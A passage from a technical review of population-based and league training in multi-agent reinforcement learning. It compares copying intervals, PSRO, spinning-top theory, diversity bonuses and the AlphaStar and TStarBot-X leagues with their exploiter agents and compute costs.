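probability of choosing agent j ∝ exp(−(w − 0.5)² / 2σ²), with σ = 1/6

Here w is the estimated probability that the first agent beats agent j. A candidate that the first agent would beat 90% of the time was about one-eighteenth as likely to be chosen as an equally strong one. This kept match results uncertain enough for the agents to learn from them.

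A win or loss after 4,500 actions gives little information about which actions helped, and an agent trained on that signal alone learned nothing. Each agent in the population therefore had its own internal rewards for 13 events, such as picking up a flag or tagging an opponent. These rewards started at random values, and the program copied and altered them along with the other settings. Reinforcement learning trained each agent to maximise its own internal rewards, and the copying favoured agents whose rewards led to wins. Each agent trained for 2 billion steps, or about 450,000 games.

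Forty people with experience of first-person games then played in a tournament with the agents. A pair of agents captured an average of 16 more flags per game than a pair of humans. Some of the advantage came from accuracy, since the agents landed 80% of their tags and the humans 48%. But agents limited to roughly human accuracy still won more often than people did.

Two professional games testers had more success. After six hours of practice on one fixed map, they could beat the agents consistently by learning the agents' preferred routes and avoiding them. When the map changed every game, they won only 25% of the time. So the agents were robust to new maps and teammates, but people who could study them on a single map found a weakness that 450,000 games against the rest of the population had not removed.

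A single agent trained by self-play, with the game's standard points as its reward, levelled off below strong human players. Jaderberg and colleagues also tested pairs of agents on fetching flags with no opponents, which gives a rough idea of how much the population contributed. The self-play agent's pair scored 9 flags per match. Training with a population raised this to 14, adding learned internal rewards to 23, and adding a network with fast and slow memory to 37. The population by itself therefore accounts for 5 of the 28 extra flags, although the learned rewards also depended on having a population to select them. The population's 30 agents trained for 2 billion steps each, or 60 billion in total, while the self-play baseline trained a single policy. The comparison doesn't show what that policy could have done with 30 times the training.

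### Why frequent copying rewards short-term gains

Jaderberg and colleagues named three limitations of their Capture the Flag system: the population was hard to keep diverse, the selection was greedy, and the learning updates were noisy because it is hard to tell which earlier actions earned a reward. Greedy selection compares settings by their score at the next round, regardless of what they would have led to later.

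Suppose lowering the learning rate gains an agent 10 points in the next million steps and 1 point per million after that, while keeping it high gains 5 points per million for a long time. After 1 million steps the low rate leads by 10 to 5, but after 10 million it trails by 19 to 50. An algorithm that copies the leading agent every million steps will have overwritten the high-rate agent after the first million. The same choice recurs each round, so the learning rate keeps falling until the agents can make little more than small improvements to what they already do. Good hand-made schedules often keep the rate high for much of training, which is why Dalibard and Jaderberg (2021), in *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training*, expected the original method to perform worse than those schedules.

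*Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training* (Doulazmi, Lehuger et al., 2025) showed that the settings are only part of the problem. Even when every agent's settings were fixed and the algorithm copied only weights, 32 agents that copied one another did worse on some tasks than 32 that trained separately. Repeated copying had filled the population with related agents that were all stuck in the same mediocre solution.

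Copying less often helps, but it also leaves weak agents running for longer. The best interval between copies depends on the task. *Iterated Population Based Training with Task-Agnostic Restarts* (Chebykin, Alderliesten and Bosman, 2025) reports that existing methods did best on a simulated humanoid with intervals of 10% or 33% of the training budget, and on a one-legged hopper with 1% or 3.3%. The paper's own method starts with a short interval and doubles it whenever progress stalls, giving half of the eight agents fresh random weights each time. Keeping the interval constant hurt this method more than any other change tested.

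### Number and depth together

A larger population is useful only if its members survive long enough to find different things, so the interval between copying rounds links the number of agents to the length of training. Wan and colleagues tested this on the hopper task. Their method uses a statistical model to choose new settings and periodically starts a new generation of networks that learn by imitating the best of the old ones. Increasing the population from 8 to 24 agents, at 150 million steps each, improved results only slightly. Training 24 agents for 300 million steps each, with 10 million steps between copying rounds, improved them greatly.

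That last configuration used six times as many steps as the original, 7.2 billion against 1.2 billion. Wan and colleagues don't report a run with eight agents, 300 million steps and the longer interval, so the gain could have come mostly from longer training. The result is consistent with more agents and longer training each making the other more effective, but it doesn't establish this.

Doulazmi and colleagues avoid choosing a single interval by dividing 32 agents into four groups of eight, which copy every 1, 10, 25 and 50 million steps respectively. The groups also exchange agents. If an agent from a slower group outperforms a weak agent in a faster one, the faster group copies the better agent's weights and settings. A slower group copies only the weights from a faster one, so a learning rate that has collapsed in a fast group can't spread to a slow one.

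Their results can also be used to compare one agent trained for a long time with many trained briefly, though they don't make this comparison. The table gives the best agent's score for each population.

| | One agent, default settings | 32 agents, ordinary copying | 32 independent agents | 32 agents, ordinary copying | 32 agents, four intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps per agent | 1 billion | 50 million | 1 billion | 1 billion | 1 billion |
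| Total steps | 1 billion | 1.6 billion | 32 billion | 32 billion | 32 billion |
| Humanoid | 14,934 | 8,348 | 17,713 | 16,171 | 23,793 |
| Hopper | 1,822 | 2,542 | 2,498 | 2,519 | 2,819 |
| Ant | 7,102 | 6,820 | 9,050 | 7,900 | 9,654 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,262 | 4,914 | 5,503 | 5,143 | 5,837 |
| Walker2D | 4,261 | 3,822 | 7,005 | 3,870 | 9,545 |

One agent trained for a billion steps beat 32 agents trained for 50 million each on three of the five tasks, with fewer steps in total. The comparison somewhat favours the single agent, because its default settings came partly from earlier tuning that the step count leaves out. On Walker2D, ordinary copying gained almost nothing from another 950 million steps per agent, and finished below the single agent despite using 32 times as much compute. The version with four intervals did best on every task at a billion steps.

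More agents don't reliably fix greedy copying. In preliminary tests on the humanoid, Doulazmi and colleagues found that their own method improved a lot from 16 to 32 agents and much less from 32 to 64, while greedy copying got worse at 64. They suggest that a larger population finds an attractive local optimum sooner, and every agent then copies it. Using 80 agents helped greedy copying a lot on the hopper but not enough on Walker2D.

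### Recent work on language models

*Two-Time-Scale Learning Dynamics* (2026) treats population-based training as two nested optimisations: an inner loop of short gradient updates and an outer loop that selects settings. *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same structure to language models. Xu, Petrenko and colleagues trained eight copies of a model on tasks with checkable answers and compared them with eight independent runs using the same compute. They replaced a model with a copy of a stronger one only when it was far behind.

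The benefit depended on how good the initial settings were. On a set of logic puzzles with poorly chosen settings, average accuracy was 41% for the independent runs and 76% for the linked ones. Copying without altering the settings reached 70%, so most of the gain came from abandoning failing runs. With well-tuned settings, average accuracy rose only from 75.4% to 77.6%. The accuracy of the model with the best validation score, which is the one a researcher would keep, rose from 78.0% to 78.1%.

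Doubling the population to 16 raised the highest test score from 79.4% to 81.0%, at twice the compute. The comparison uses one run of each size and only the best evaluation from each run. That best score would tend to rise with more models even if the models were no better on average.

### One good score is not coverage

In another of Xu and colleagues' experiments, linking the models cut the standard deviation of their scores from 3.4 percentage points to 0.6. That consistency is useful for getting one reliable model. But because the models had been copying one another, it could also mean they had become too alike to serve as varied opponents, although similar scores don't prove similar behaviour.

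Copying can even remove the only agent that beats the one being copied. If each agent in the earlier population of two rocks, a paper and a scissors is scored by its average result against the others, paper scores 1/3, the rocks score 0 and scissors scores −1/3, so scissors copies paper. The two rocks now lose to both papers, and over the next two rounds they copy paper as well. Unless an agent learns another move in the meantime, the population ends as four papers, which lose every game to scissors.

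## The case for many opponents: games in which strategies form cycles

Self-play can cycle indefinitely in a game like rock-paper-scissors. Training against a varied set of opponents makes this less likely, which is the basic argument for training many agents in competitive games. If a population keeps its old agents as opponents, it still has the ones that played scissors after newer agents stop playing it.

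The case for many opponents is stronger the more cyclic the game is. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that any symmetric two-player zero-sum game splits into a transitive part, where the difference between two agents' ratings determines the result, and a cyclic part, where each agent's wins and losses cancel out over all possible opponents. Most games have both parts. In a purely transitive game, any agent that beats the latest one also beats all the earlier ones, so training a single agent by self-play keeps improving it.

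### Choosing the next opponent

Self-play can keep cycling through strategies even when a better one is available. In the earlier version of rock-paper-scissors with a fourth strategy, X, no strategy beats X, and X beats each of the other three by 0.4 on average. But the best response to rock is still paper, which scores 1 against it, while X scores only 0.4. The same is true at every step of the cycle, so an agent that always learns the best response to its latest version never tries X.

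Fictitious play, double oracle and policy-space response oracles (PSRO) avoid this by training each new agent against a mixture of earlier ones. Perez Nieves and colleagues treat these methods and self-play as versions of the same loop, differing mainly in how much weight they give each earlier agent.

| Method | Opponents for the next agent | Policies in order, starting from rock |
|---|---|---|
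| Self-play | The latest agent | rock, paper, scissors, rock, … |
| Fictitious play | All earlier agents, weighted equally | rock, paper, paper, X, X, … |
| Double oracle and PSRO | The equilibrium mixture of earlier agents | rock, paper, scissors, X |

Fictitious play, which dates from 1951, outputs the average of all the policies so far. In the example, paper is the best response to rock, and also to an even mixture of rock and paper, against which it scores 0.5 and X scores 0.4. Paper is therefore added twice, and the mixture becomes one-third rock and two-thirds paper. Paper scores only 0.33 against that, so X becomes the best response and remains so. However, the early policies stay in the average, so the exploitability of the average is 1.2/n with n policies, and reducing it to 0.01 takes 120 policies.

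Double oracle instead uses the equilibrium of the existing policies. As in plain rock-paper-scissors, the first three policies are rock, paper and scissors, but here X beats their equal mixture and becomes the fourth policy. The equilibrium then consists of X alone, and exploitability is 0. The method requires a game small enough to list every strategy and calculate exact best responses, and in the worst case it adds every strategy in the game before it stops.

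PSRO replaces the exact calculation with reinforcement learning:

1. Compute the equilibrium of the current payoff table.
2. Train a new agent against opponents drawn from that equilibrium.
3. Play the new agent against every earlier agent and add the results to the table.
4. Stop if the new agent can't beat the equilibrium mixture. Otherwise, repeat.

Each pass takes one full training run plus a set of games against every existing agent, so adding a 16th agent takes one training run and 15 sets of games. If the two players have different roles, each pass requires a best response for each role. The total also includes the final training run, which produces no better agent. Fictitious play doesn't need the payoff table, because it picks past opponents with equal probability, but it may need many more training runs.

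Balduzzi and colleagues compared these methods on two highly cyclic games, giving each method the same number of best-response calculations. In Colonel Blotto, each player divides 10 coins among three areas, and the player with more coins in an area wins it. Differentiable Lotto is a continuous relative of Blotto. PSRO and a version of it that weights all earlier agents equally did about equally well, and self-play did worst when only its final agent was used. When they kept every agent that self-play had produced, self-play slightly beat both other methods in Blotto but still came last in Lotto. At least in Blotto, then, most of self-play's disadvantage came from discarding its old agents, and keeping them requires no extra training.

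### Layers of skill

*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) offers a theory of how many opponents are enough. Suppose we could sort all the strategies in a game into layers, so that every strategy in one layer beats every strategy in the layers below it. Cycles would then exist only within layers. Czarnecki and colleagues hypothesise that in games people enjoy, the stacked layers are shaped like a spinning top: small at the top, because few strategies are excellent; large in the middle, because many mediocre styles counter one another; and small at the bottom, because few strategies lose to everything.

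"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" shows how wide the middle can be by constructing strategies that identify themselves to each other. In Go, each player could spend 180 moves filling its own half of the board in an order that encodes an identity number. Both players would then look up the two numbers in a shared table, and the listed loser would resign. The table can contain any pattern of wins, including one long cycle, and there is room for about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ identities. Even tic-tac-toe allows any pattern of wins among 47 strategies. Training doesn't require anything like 2¹⁰⁰⁰ opponents, because an agent rewarded for winning would have no reason to resign because of the table. But the example shows that no set of training opponents could cover every cycle in the game.

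Their main result on population size applies to a loop that keeps a population of N members and, at each step, replaces one of them with a new strategy that beats every current member. If the population has reached a layer above the widest one, the loop is certain to converge as long as N is at least the size of the strongest layer reached so far. If all the members are below the widest layer, N has to be at least the size of the widest layer for that guarantee to hold.

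In the proof, a newcomer that beats every member of the population must come from the population's strongest layer or a higher one. If it comes from that strongest layer, the next newcomer must beat it too. A layer of at most N strategies soon runs out of candidates, so a later newcomer must come from a higher layer.

This size is enough to guarantee progress, but smaller populations can also succeed. In the four-strategy game, rock, paper and scissors form a layer of three, with X above them. Training to beat just rock and paper would still lead to X, because no other strategy beats both.

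Few games can be sorted this neatly, so Czarnecki and colleagues also define Nash clusters, which exist in any game of this kind with a finite number of strategies. The first cluster contains the strategies used in the equilibrium of the full game. The second contains those used in the equilibrium after the first cluster is removed, and so on until no strategies remain. In the four-strategy game, the first cluster is X and the second is rock, paper and scissors. Each cluster as a whole beats or ties with every later cluster, although some of its members may lose to members of a later one.

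If a population contains an entire Nash cluster, then any strategy that beats every member of the population must belong to a stronger cluster. Otherwise, the strategy would have been available when the equilibrium that defines the cluster was computed, and no available strategy can beat every strategy in that equilibrium. This theorem is the clearest theoretical reason to want varied opponents, because the guarantee no longer holds if the population lacks even one member of the cluster.

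### A critical population size

Czarnecki and colleagues tested the idea on nine games, including Connect Four, tic-tac-toe, small versions of Go and Hex, and StarCraft II. For the board games, they generated 2,000 players per game from standard search programs. They varied the programs' search depth and random choices, and included some that tried to lose. Removing duplicates left about 1,000 players per game. For StarCraft they used 900 agents from AlphaStar's training.

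The simulated learner started with the weakest players in the table. At each step it replaced the oldest member of its population with the weakest player that beat the population on average. Small populations went round in cycles. Larger ones reached a higher level before getting stuck, and above a critical size nearly all converged on the strongest players.

Two artificial games behaved differently. In one, the difference between Elo ratings (a standard measure of playing strength) fully determined each result, and a population of one was enough. In the other, the Disc game, no population size prevented cycling. Agents in the Disc game are points v and w in a circle, and the score is

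φ(v, w) = v₁w₂ − v₂w₁

Because this formula is linear in w, playing against a population gives the same average score as playing against a single opponent at the population's average position. The learner therefore gets no more information from 100 opponents than from that one. Also, no agent beats all the others, since the agent at the centre ties with everyone and every other agent loses to someone.

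In the simulation, a newcomer only had to beat the population on average, while the theorem requires it to beat every member. Suppose the population in the four-strategy game is rock and paper. Under the theorem's rule, the next member must be X. Under the simulation's rule, a second paper also qualifies, because it beats rock and ties with paper. The learner chooses the weakest candidate, so it adds paper and then keeps cycling through rock, paper and scissors without ever reaching X. Only X qualifies when rock, paper and scissors are all in the population, so the simulated learner needs three opponents to find X, while two are enough under the theorem's rule. Even with three, it can lose X again, because scissors beats a population of paper, scissors and X on average, and the learner chooses scissors over X as the weaker candidate. PSRO also trains against a weighted average, so its new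 agents can lose to some members of the population.

### Evidence from human chess

Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, looked for the spinning-top shape in over a billion human games from two online chess servers. They treated each narrow band of Elo ratings as one strategy and filled in the payoff table with the average result between each pair of bands, using a sample of 120,000 games a month from the larger server. The largest Nash clusters were at ratings of roughly 1300 to 1700, where most players are also rated. When they ran a simulation like Czarnecki and colleagues', it converged from a starting population of 50, about the size of the largest clusters.

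This doesn't mean that someone training a chess program needs 50 agents, because each of the 50 strategies is a rating band that averages over many people with different openings and styles. Two players rated 1500 might have nothing else in common, and the table doesn't show how they differ.

Some of the cycles may also be noise. Players with similar ratings score close to even, so a weaker band can easily beat a stronger one in a small sample. Czarnecki and colleagues found that adding random noise to a purely transitive game made its Nash clusters much larger. When two bands had not played each other, Sanjaya and colleagues used a result predicted from their ratings, and predicted results can't form a cycle among themselves. This would make the top and bottom of the scale, where there are few players, look more orderly than the middle, which is the pattern they report.

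They also caution against taking the size of the largest Nash cluster as the necessary population size. Covering one cluster guarantees that the next strategy will be stronger, but not that the population will go on to cover the next cluster. Nash clusters are also looser than true layers, so the result about layer sizes doesn't apply to them.

### Rewarding agents for being different

Since progress depends on covering a cluster, it may help to reward each new agent for differing from the earlier ones. Balduzzi and colleagues tried this with rectified PSRO, which trains each agent in the equilibrium only against opponents that it already beats or ties, so that it builds on its strengths and ignores its weaknesses. With the same number of best-response calculations, rectified PSRO beat self-play and the other two forms of PSRO in Blotto and Lotto.

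Perez Nieves and colleagues point out that rectified PSRO fails in the four-strategy game because it stops before finding X. Rock trains only against rock and scissors, where it averages 0.5 and X would average 0.4. Paper and scissors each face the equivalent comparison, so training doesn't move any of the three toward X.

Perez Nieves and colleagues instead train each new agent to maximise its score plus a bonus for increasing the population's expected cardinality. They tested this on payoff tables from 28 games, including one with 888 AlphaStar agents. Exploitability came close to zero in almost all of them. On the AlphaStar table, this took a population of about 50, while the other methods levelled off at higher exploitability. Each member of that population could itself be a mixture of several AlphaStar agents, so the result doesn't show that 50 trained networks would be enough.

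Their comparison counts iterations, but each iteration takes more computation with the bonus. By their own analysis, operations per iteration grow by a factor of the population size, so they would be on the order of 50 times higher with 50 members. In a game where agents must learn by playing, calculating each candidate's bonus also requires playing it against the whole population. The AlphaStar test involved no such training, because all 888 agents already existed.

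*Unifying Behavioral and Response Diversity for Open-ended Learning in Zero-sum Games* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2021) uses two bonuses. One rewards an agent for reaching unfamiliar situations and taking unfamiliar actions in them, and the other rewards it for getting results that no mixture of existing agents can reproduce. The paper compares several methods on a game in which each player picks a point on a plane with nine peaks. Being near a peak is good, but the peaks also beat one another in cycles, so a strong population has to cover all nine. Exploitability in this paper is the sum of both players' possible gains, which is twice the figure that the earlier formula gives.

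| Method | Exploitability |
|---|---|
| PSRO | 0.547 |
| Rectified PSRO | 0.549 |
| Pipeline-PSRO, no diversity bonus | 0.132 |
| PSRO with expected cardinality | 0.132 |
| Pipeline-PSRO with the behaviour bonus | 0.411 |
| Pipeline-PSRO with the results bonus | 0.138 |
| Pipeline-PSRO with both bonuses | 0.133 |

Pipeline-PSRO, a version of PSRO that trains several best responses in parallel, accounts for essentially all of the improvement, and the behaviour bonus by itself made results much worse. Liu and colleagues argue that exploitability understates the value of diverse populations because it is calculated for only one mixture of the agents. They propose measuring how well the best possible mixture does against its toughest opponent. By that measure, the version with both bonuses does best against the strongest opponents they tried, but only slightly, at −0.122 compared with −0.125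 for Pipeline-PSRO without a bonus. All of these agents were trained very little, with only five gradient steps for each best response.

The results in football were better. Liu and colleagues trained six methods for 300,000 steps each in Google Research Football, a simulated eleven-a-side game. A new policy joined the population once its win rate settled, or after 50,000 steps at the latest, so each population had at least six policies. PSRO with both bonuses had a win rate of 74% against self-play and 78% against ordinary PSRO. This is good evidence that diversity bonuses can help when training steps are equal. However, the 300,000 steps don't include the extensive tuning of the bonus weights.

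### Finding a stronger agent takes training

The theory assumes that training can produce a policy that beats the whole population at each step, which is the part of the process that takes the most computing. In the simulations, finding such a policy meant looking through a table of about 1,000 finished players, which takes almost no computing. In practice it requires a training run, which may have to be long because the new agent must learn to handle many different opponents.

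Suppose a researcher has the 16 billion steps from the earlier example and decides that the game needs 50 opponents. Each agent then gets 320 million steps. If learning to beat the others takes a billion, the new agents won't manage it, and the population will grow without getting stronger. With a billion steps each, there would be only 16 agents, which might not cover the cluster. If the game requires both 50 agents and a billion steps for each, the budget is too small however it is divided.

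A policy that beats every member of the population may not exist. In a perfectly layered game, such a policy always exists until the population reaches the top layer. When the layers are Nash clusters, a stronger cluster might beat a weaker one only as a mixture, because each of its policies loses to some policy in the weaker cluster.

Liu and colleagues point out that adding an agent can even make the population's equilibrium mixture easier to exploit. Suppose the only policy so far plays rock half the time and scissors half the time, which has an exploitability of 0.5 by the earlier formula. A new agent that always plays rock beats this policy, so the equilibrium between the two is to always play rock. Paper beats that equilibrium in every game, so exploitability rises to 1, even though the population is now more varied and has a stronger member by its own payoff table.

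A researcher also can't find out in advance how many opponents are enough. Czarnecki and colleagues acknowledge that there is no simple way to measure the widest layer without going through the whole game tree, and anyone who could do that could solve the game directly. They offer the theory to explain why training against a limited set of past agents can work, not to choose the number of opponents.

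The spinning top can also support the case for fewer agents. If the layers narrow higher up, an agent that starts higher has fewer styles to deal with. Czarnecki and colleagues note that learning from human games, searching ahead during play, or using a better network can all give an agent a higher start, and they expect simpler training methods to be enough from there. Self-play's success in chess and Go is consistent with this. Their comparison of several well-known systems isn't an independent test of the idea, because they infer how much of the spinning top each system had to explore from how complicated its training method was.

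In some games, the range of strategies doesn't narrow as play gets stronger. Czarnecki and colleagues found that the Nash clusters in Blotto kept growing with skill, because a strong player has to be unpredictable about which areas get the most coins. Kuhn poker, a three-card version of poker, seemed to follow a similar pattern. In such games, better training might increase the number of strategies an agent has to prepare for.

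But preparing for more strategies doesn't necessarily require more agents. In the theory, every agent is deterministic, which Czarnecki and colleagues justify by noting that trained networks often become nearly so. A network that randomises can play rock, paper and scissors each a third of the time, so it can replace three deterministic agents. This may help explain why well-tuned methods that train a single agent can match PSRO in games with hidden information.

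## The case for specialised opponents: the AlphaStar league

An opponent can be useful without being a good all-round player. One that always plays scissors, for example, exposes an agent that plays too much paper. If some opponents only have to expose weaknesses, a researcher can train them briefly and reserve the long training for the main agent. This is the idea behind a league, a population whose members have different training goals and choose opponents by rule.

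*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes the best-known league, which trained DeepMind's AlphaStar. In StarCraft II, two players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time, and neither can see most of what the other is doing. Each plays one of three races (Terran, Protoss or Zerg), which have different units. An agent has about 10²⁶ possible actions at each step, and many strategies counter one another in cycles.

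### Who plays whom

The league trained 12 agents at once, in three roles. Every agent began as a network trained to imitate human games.

| | Main agents | Main exploiters | League exploiters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 3, one per race | 3, one per race | 6, two per race |
| Purpose | Beat everyone | Find weaknesses in the main agents | Find weaknesses the whole league shares |
| Opponents | 35% current main agents; 50% all checkpoints; 15% past main exploiters and main-agent checkpoints it can no longer beat | Current main agents, or their older checkpoints if the current ones are too strong | All checkpoints |
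| When a frozen copy joins the league | Every 2 billion steps | On beating all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | On beating every player in the league in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps |
| What happens next | Training continues | Reset to the human-imitating network | 25% chance of the same reset |

Suppose the main Terran agent neglects its defences against aircraft. A main exploiter learns an early air attack and wins most of its games. A frozen copy of the exploiter then joins the league, and the main agent keeps playing against that copy until it learns to defend.

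Meanwhile, the exploiter is reset to a policy that imitates humans, which makes it more likely to find a different weakness next time. Its air attack might fail against a well-prepared opponent, but that doesn't matter because the exploiter is only used to find weaknesses.

### Choosing opponents by difficulty

A league soon contains hundreds of checkpoints, most of which the main agent already beats. Giving them all equal weight, as fictitious play does, wastes many games on easy wins. Vinyals and colleagues instead used prioritised fictitious self-play. If x(B) is the probability that the learning agent beats checkpoint B, then

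probability of playing B = f(x(B)) / Σ f(x(C)), summed over all candidates C

The usual choice of f is f_hard(x) = (1 − x)ᵖ, which favours the opponents that beat the agent most often. A larger p makes this effect stronger. The alternative, f_var(x) = x(1 − x), favours opponents near the agent's level, as the Capture the Flag system did. Main exploiters and struggling main agents use f_var.

If the agent beats three opponents 90%, 50% and 10% of the time, f_hard with p = 1 gives them weights of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. These add up to 1.5, so the hardest opponent gets 0.9/1.5 = 60% of the games.

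| Rule | Easy (agent wins 90%) | Even (50%) | Hard (10%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal probability | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| f_hard, p = 1 | 7% | 33% | 60% |
| f_hard, p = 2 | 1% | 23% | 76% |
| f_var | 21% | 58% | 21% |

The rule matters more when there are many opponents. For example, an agent might beat each of 99 checkpoints 99% of the time, but beat one exploiter only 30% of the time. With equal probabilities, the exploiter appears in 1% of games, and the agent could ignore it with almost no effect on its average score. With f_hard, the exploiter appears in 41% of games if p = 1, and 98% if p = 2. The agent therefore has to deal with its worst match-up, even though its average score was already high.

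### Twelve agents and almost 900 checkpoints

The league trained 12 agents at a time for 44 days. It saved almost 900 frozen copies of them as players, an average of about 75 for each agent, or one per agent every 14 hours.

Neither number describes the exploiters well, because they kept starting over. Judging by the step limits, a main exploiter restarted about once a day and a league exploiter about once every two days. Over 44 days, the three main exploiters would have gone through roughly 130 short training runs, and the six league exploiters another 130. The league therefore consisted of three very long training runs and about 260 short ones, all starting from agents trained to imitate humans.

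Nearly all the cycles involved exploiters, which were trained in short runs. Vinyals and colleagues counted trios of players in which the first beat the second, the second beat the third, and the third beat the first, each at least 70% of the time. About 3 million of these cycles included an exploiter, and only about 200 consisted entirely of main agents. Part of this gap arises because far more of the possible trios include an exploiter. But if a third of the checkpoints came from main agents, cycles would still be more than 500 times as common among trios with an exploiter as among trios of main agents. Newer main agents beat older ones, so a population of only main-agent checkpoints would have been large but would have contained few ways to win.

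### What the league cost

Each of the 12 agents used 32 of Google's third-generation tensor processing units (TPUs), which are processors built for neural networks. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022), in *Reincarnating Reinforcement Learning*, estimated what an independent researcher would pay to repeat the training:

12 agents × 32 TPUs × 1,056 hours × $8 = $3,244,032

They call the 32 TPUs "chips", but $8 an hour is the price of a board with four chips. According to Google Cloud's *TPU v3*, each chip has two cores, and a single rented TPU has eight cores, or four chips. Data Center Knowledge's *You Can Now Rent an Entire AI Supercomputer from Google Cloud* gives a price of $32 an hour for 32 cores, which is also $8 for eight.

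The hardware that Vinyals and colleagues list shows that boards are the right unit. Each agent used 16 eight-core devices to choose actions during games and 128 more cores for learning, for a total of 256 cores, or 32 boards. The estimate is therefore right, except that "chips" should be "boards". With only 32 chips per agent, the bill would have been about $810,000.

The $3.2 million doesn't include tuning, evaluation, or the roughly 50,000 processor cores that ran the games. Nine of the 12 agents were exploiters, so about $2.4 million was spent on training these opponents. Each exploiter run was short, but together these runs used three times as much TPU time as the main agents.

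### What the exploiters added

Vinyals and colleagues tested parts of the design in a smaller setting, with one map, only Protoss against Protoss, and a limit of 10 billion steps. They rated the main agents on an Elo scale where an agent that does nothing scores 0 and the strongest built-in bot they tested scores 603. They also measured how well each league as a whole did against another when both used their equilibrium mixture of players.

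| League | Rating of main agents | Performance of whole league |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
| With main and league exploiters | 1,824 | 62% |

Under the paper's rating formula, the 284-point gain from adding both kinds of exploiter means that the main agent would win roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of its games against one trained without them. The whole-league figures are harder to interpret because a league with more players can mix more strategies, which can raise its score even if its main agent is no better. The ratings may also slightly favour the full league, since 20 of the test opponents were league exploiters from the original training.

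The more serious problem is that the limit of 10 billion steps appears to apply to each agent, in which case adding exploiters also increased the total compute. With the original proportions of main agents to exploiters, the full league would have used four times as much compute as the main agent alone. Vinyals and colleagues don't report how well a main agent would do if it were given all of that compute. The experiment is good evidence that exploiters help if the extra compute is available, but not that they are the best use of it.

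The comparison of opponent-selection rules doesn't have this problem, because it involves only main agents. The last column shows the agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions, averaged over training.

| Opponents | Rating | Worst win rate against past versions |
|---|---|---|
| All past versions, equally | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions, prioritised | 1,273 | 70% |
| Current version (self-play) | 1,519 | 46% |
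| Half self-play, half prioritised | 1,540 | 71% |

Self-play alone rated almost as high as the mixture, but it typically lost more often than not to at least one of its past versions. Adding old opponents raised the worst result by 25 percentage points without training any more agents, so the ratings alone understate how much old opponents matter.

### How much came from human games

Human demonstrations made a much larger difference than exploiters. Vinyals and colleagues used data from 971,000 games by players in the top 22% throughout training. They trained the starting network to imitate these players, penalised agents for choosing actions very differently from that network, and gave the main agents extra reward for following build orders from the data (the sequence in which a player constructs buildings and units).

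| Use of human data | Rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only, no reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning from the imitating network | 1,020 |
| With the penalty for departing from it | 1,400 |
| With human build orders as well | 1,540 |

Without human data, the agent was weaker than the game's "very easy" bot, which scored 418. Reinforcement learning from the human start gained only 84 points over plain imitation until the penalty was added. Vinyals and colleagues explain this as a problem of exploration. An agent that has learned to fight with ground units will do worse at first if it switches to aircraft, and it is very unlikely to find by chance the thousands of correct steps needed to use them well.

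This also affects the case for specialised opponents, because the exploiters were reset to the same starting point, learned from human games. A main exploiter could find a new weakness in about a day partly because it already knew how to play. Before any league training, the full system's agents ranked above 84% of human players through imitation alone.

### TStarBot-X: the same idea with less hardware

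In *TStarBot-X*, Han, Xiong and colleagues at Tencent (2020) tried to reproduce the league with 144 GPUs, playing only Zerg against Zerg on one map. Their training processed game steps at about one-thirtieth of AlphaStar's speed. They began with a smaller version of the original league, with one main agent, two main exploiters and two league exploiters. In several attempts, the main agent settled on one of two early attacks within a few days.

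Each training period would have taken over ten days if the exploiters had been given as many training steps as AlphaStar's. With fewer steps, an exploiter that was reset to a policy trained to imitate human play could hardly catch up with the main agent, which was never reset.

Han and colleagues made two changes to the exploiters. They trained separate imitating networks on human games that featured a particular unit or strategy, so that some exploiters began as specialists. They also let a new exploiter continue from an earlier one that beats the current main agent 20% to 50% of the time and that no other exploiter has continued. If several qualify, the new exploiter continues from the one with the highest win rate. It starts from the imitating network only if none qualifies.

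They then compared designs in week-long runs, each using all the hardware. In both the copy of AlphaStar's league and the new league, the main agent trained on 32 GPUs and the exploiters shared another 64. The copy had four exploiters with 16 GPUs each, while the new league had eight with 8 each. The new league produced clearly stronger main agents, although the league as a whole was only slightly stronger.

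This comparison supports changing the exploiters more strongly than the original ablations support including them. But it doesn't show that eight shallow exploiters are better than four deeper ones, because the starting networks and reset rules changed at the same time. It also didn't include a league without exploiters.

Two changes unrelated to opponents also improved results. Hand-written rules for a few critical decisions, such as which building to make after seeing enemy aircraft, helped slightly. Keeping the main agent close to its own checkpoint from about 12 hours earlier, as well as to the agent trained to imitate humans, helped a lot. In the full run, ratings climbed noticeably faster after Han and colleagues added this constraint on day 42. Part of what looked like a shortage of good opponents may therefore have been the main agent learning too slowly.

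The full run lasted 57 days and ended with 583 players: 124 main-agent checkpoints, 452 exploiters and 7 imitating networks. Google Cloud's *GPU pricing* lists the same type of GPU at $2.48 an hour. At that rate, the run's 144 GPUs would cost about $490,000, not counting its 13,440 processor cores. That is less than a sixth of the estimate for AlphaStar, but AlphaStar learned three races and played on four maps. Divided equally among the races, AlphaStar's estimated cost is about $1.1 million per race.

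TStarBot-X won 35 of 36 games against four highly ranked players. The result is less impressive than it looks because two of the players normally play other races, and the agent, unlike the humans, did not have to move a camera to see the map.

### Training exploiters with less data

Another way to make a league cheaper is to help each exploiter learn faster. An exploiter usually learns only whether it won, at the end of a game. But it trains against a frozen agent, whose network contains an estimate of how well that agent is doing at every moment. Bairamian, Marcotte and colleagues (2024), in *Minimax Exploiter*, reward the exploiter for making that estimate worse:

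reward = game reward − αγ × max Q(s′, a)

Here Q(s′, a) is the frozen agent's estimate of its future score if it takes action a in the new situation s′. The maximum is over its possible actions, γ is a discount close to 1, and α sets how much weight the estimate has in the exploiter's reward. With α = 0.01, a move that leads the frozen agent to estimate a future score of 8 lowers the exploiter's reward by about 0.08, and one that leads to an estimate of −8 raises it by about 0.08. Bairamian and colleagues also subtract a constant so that the exploiter can't gain reward by prolonging the game.

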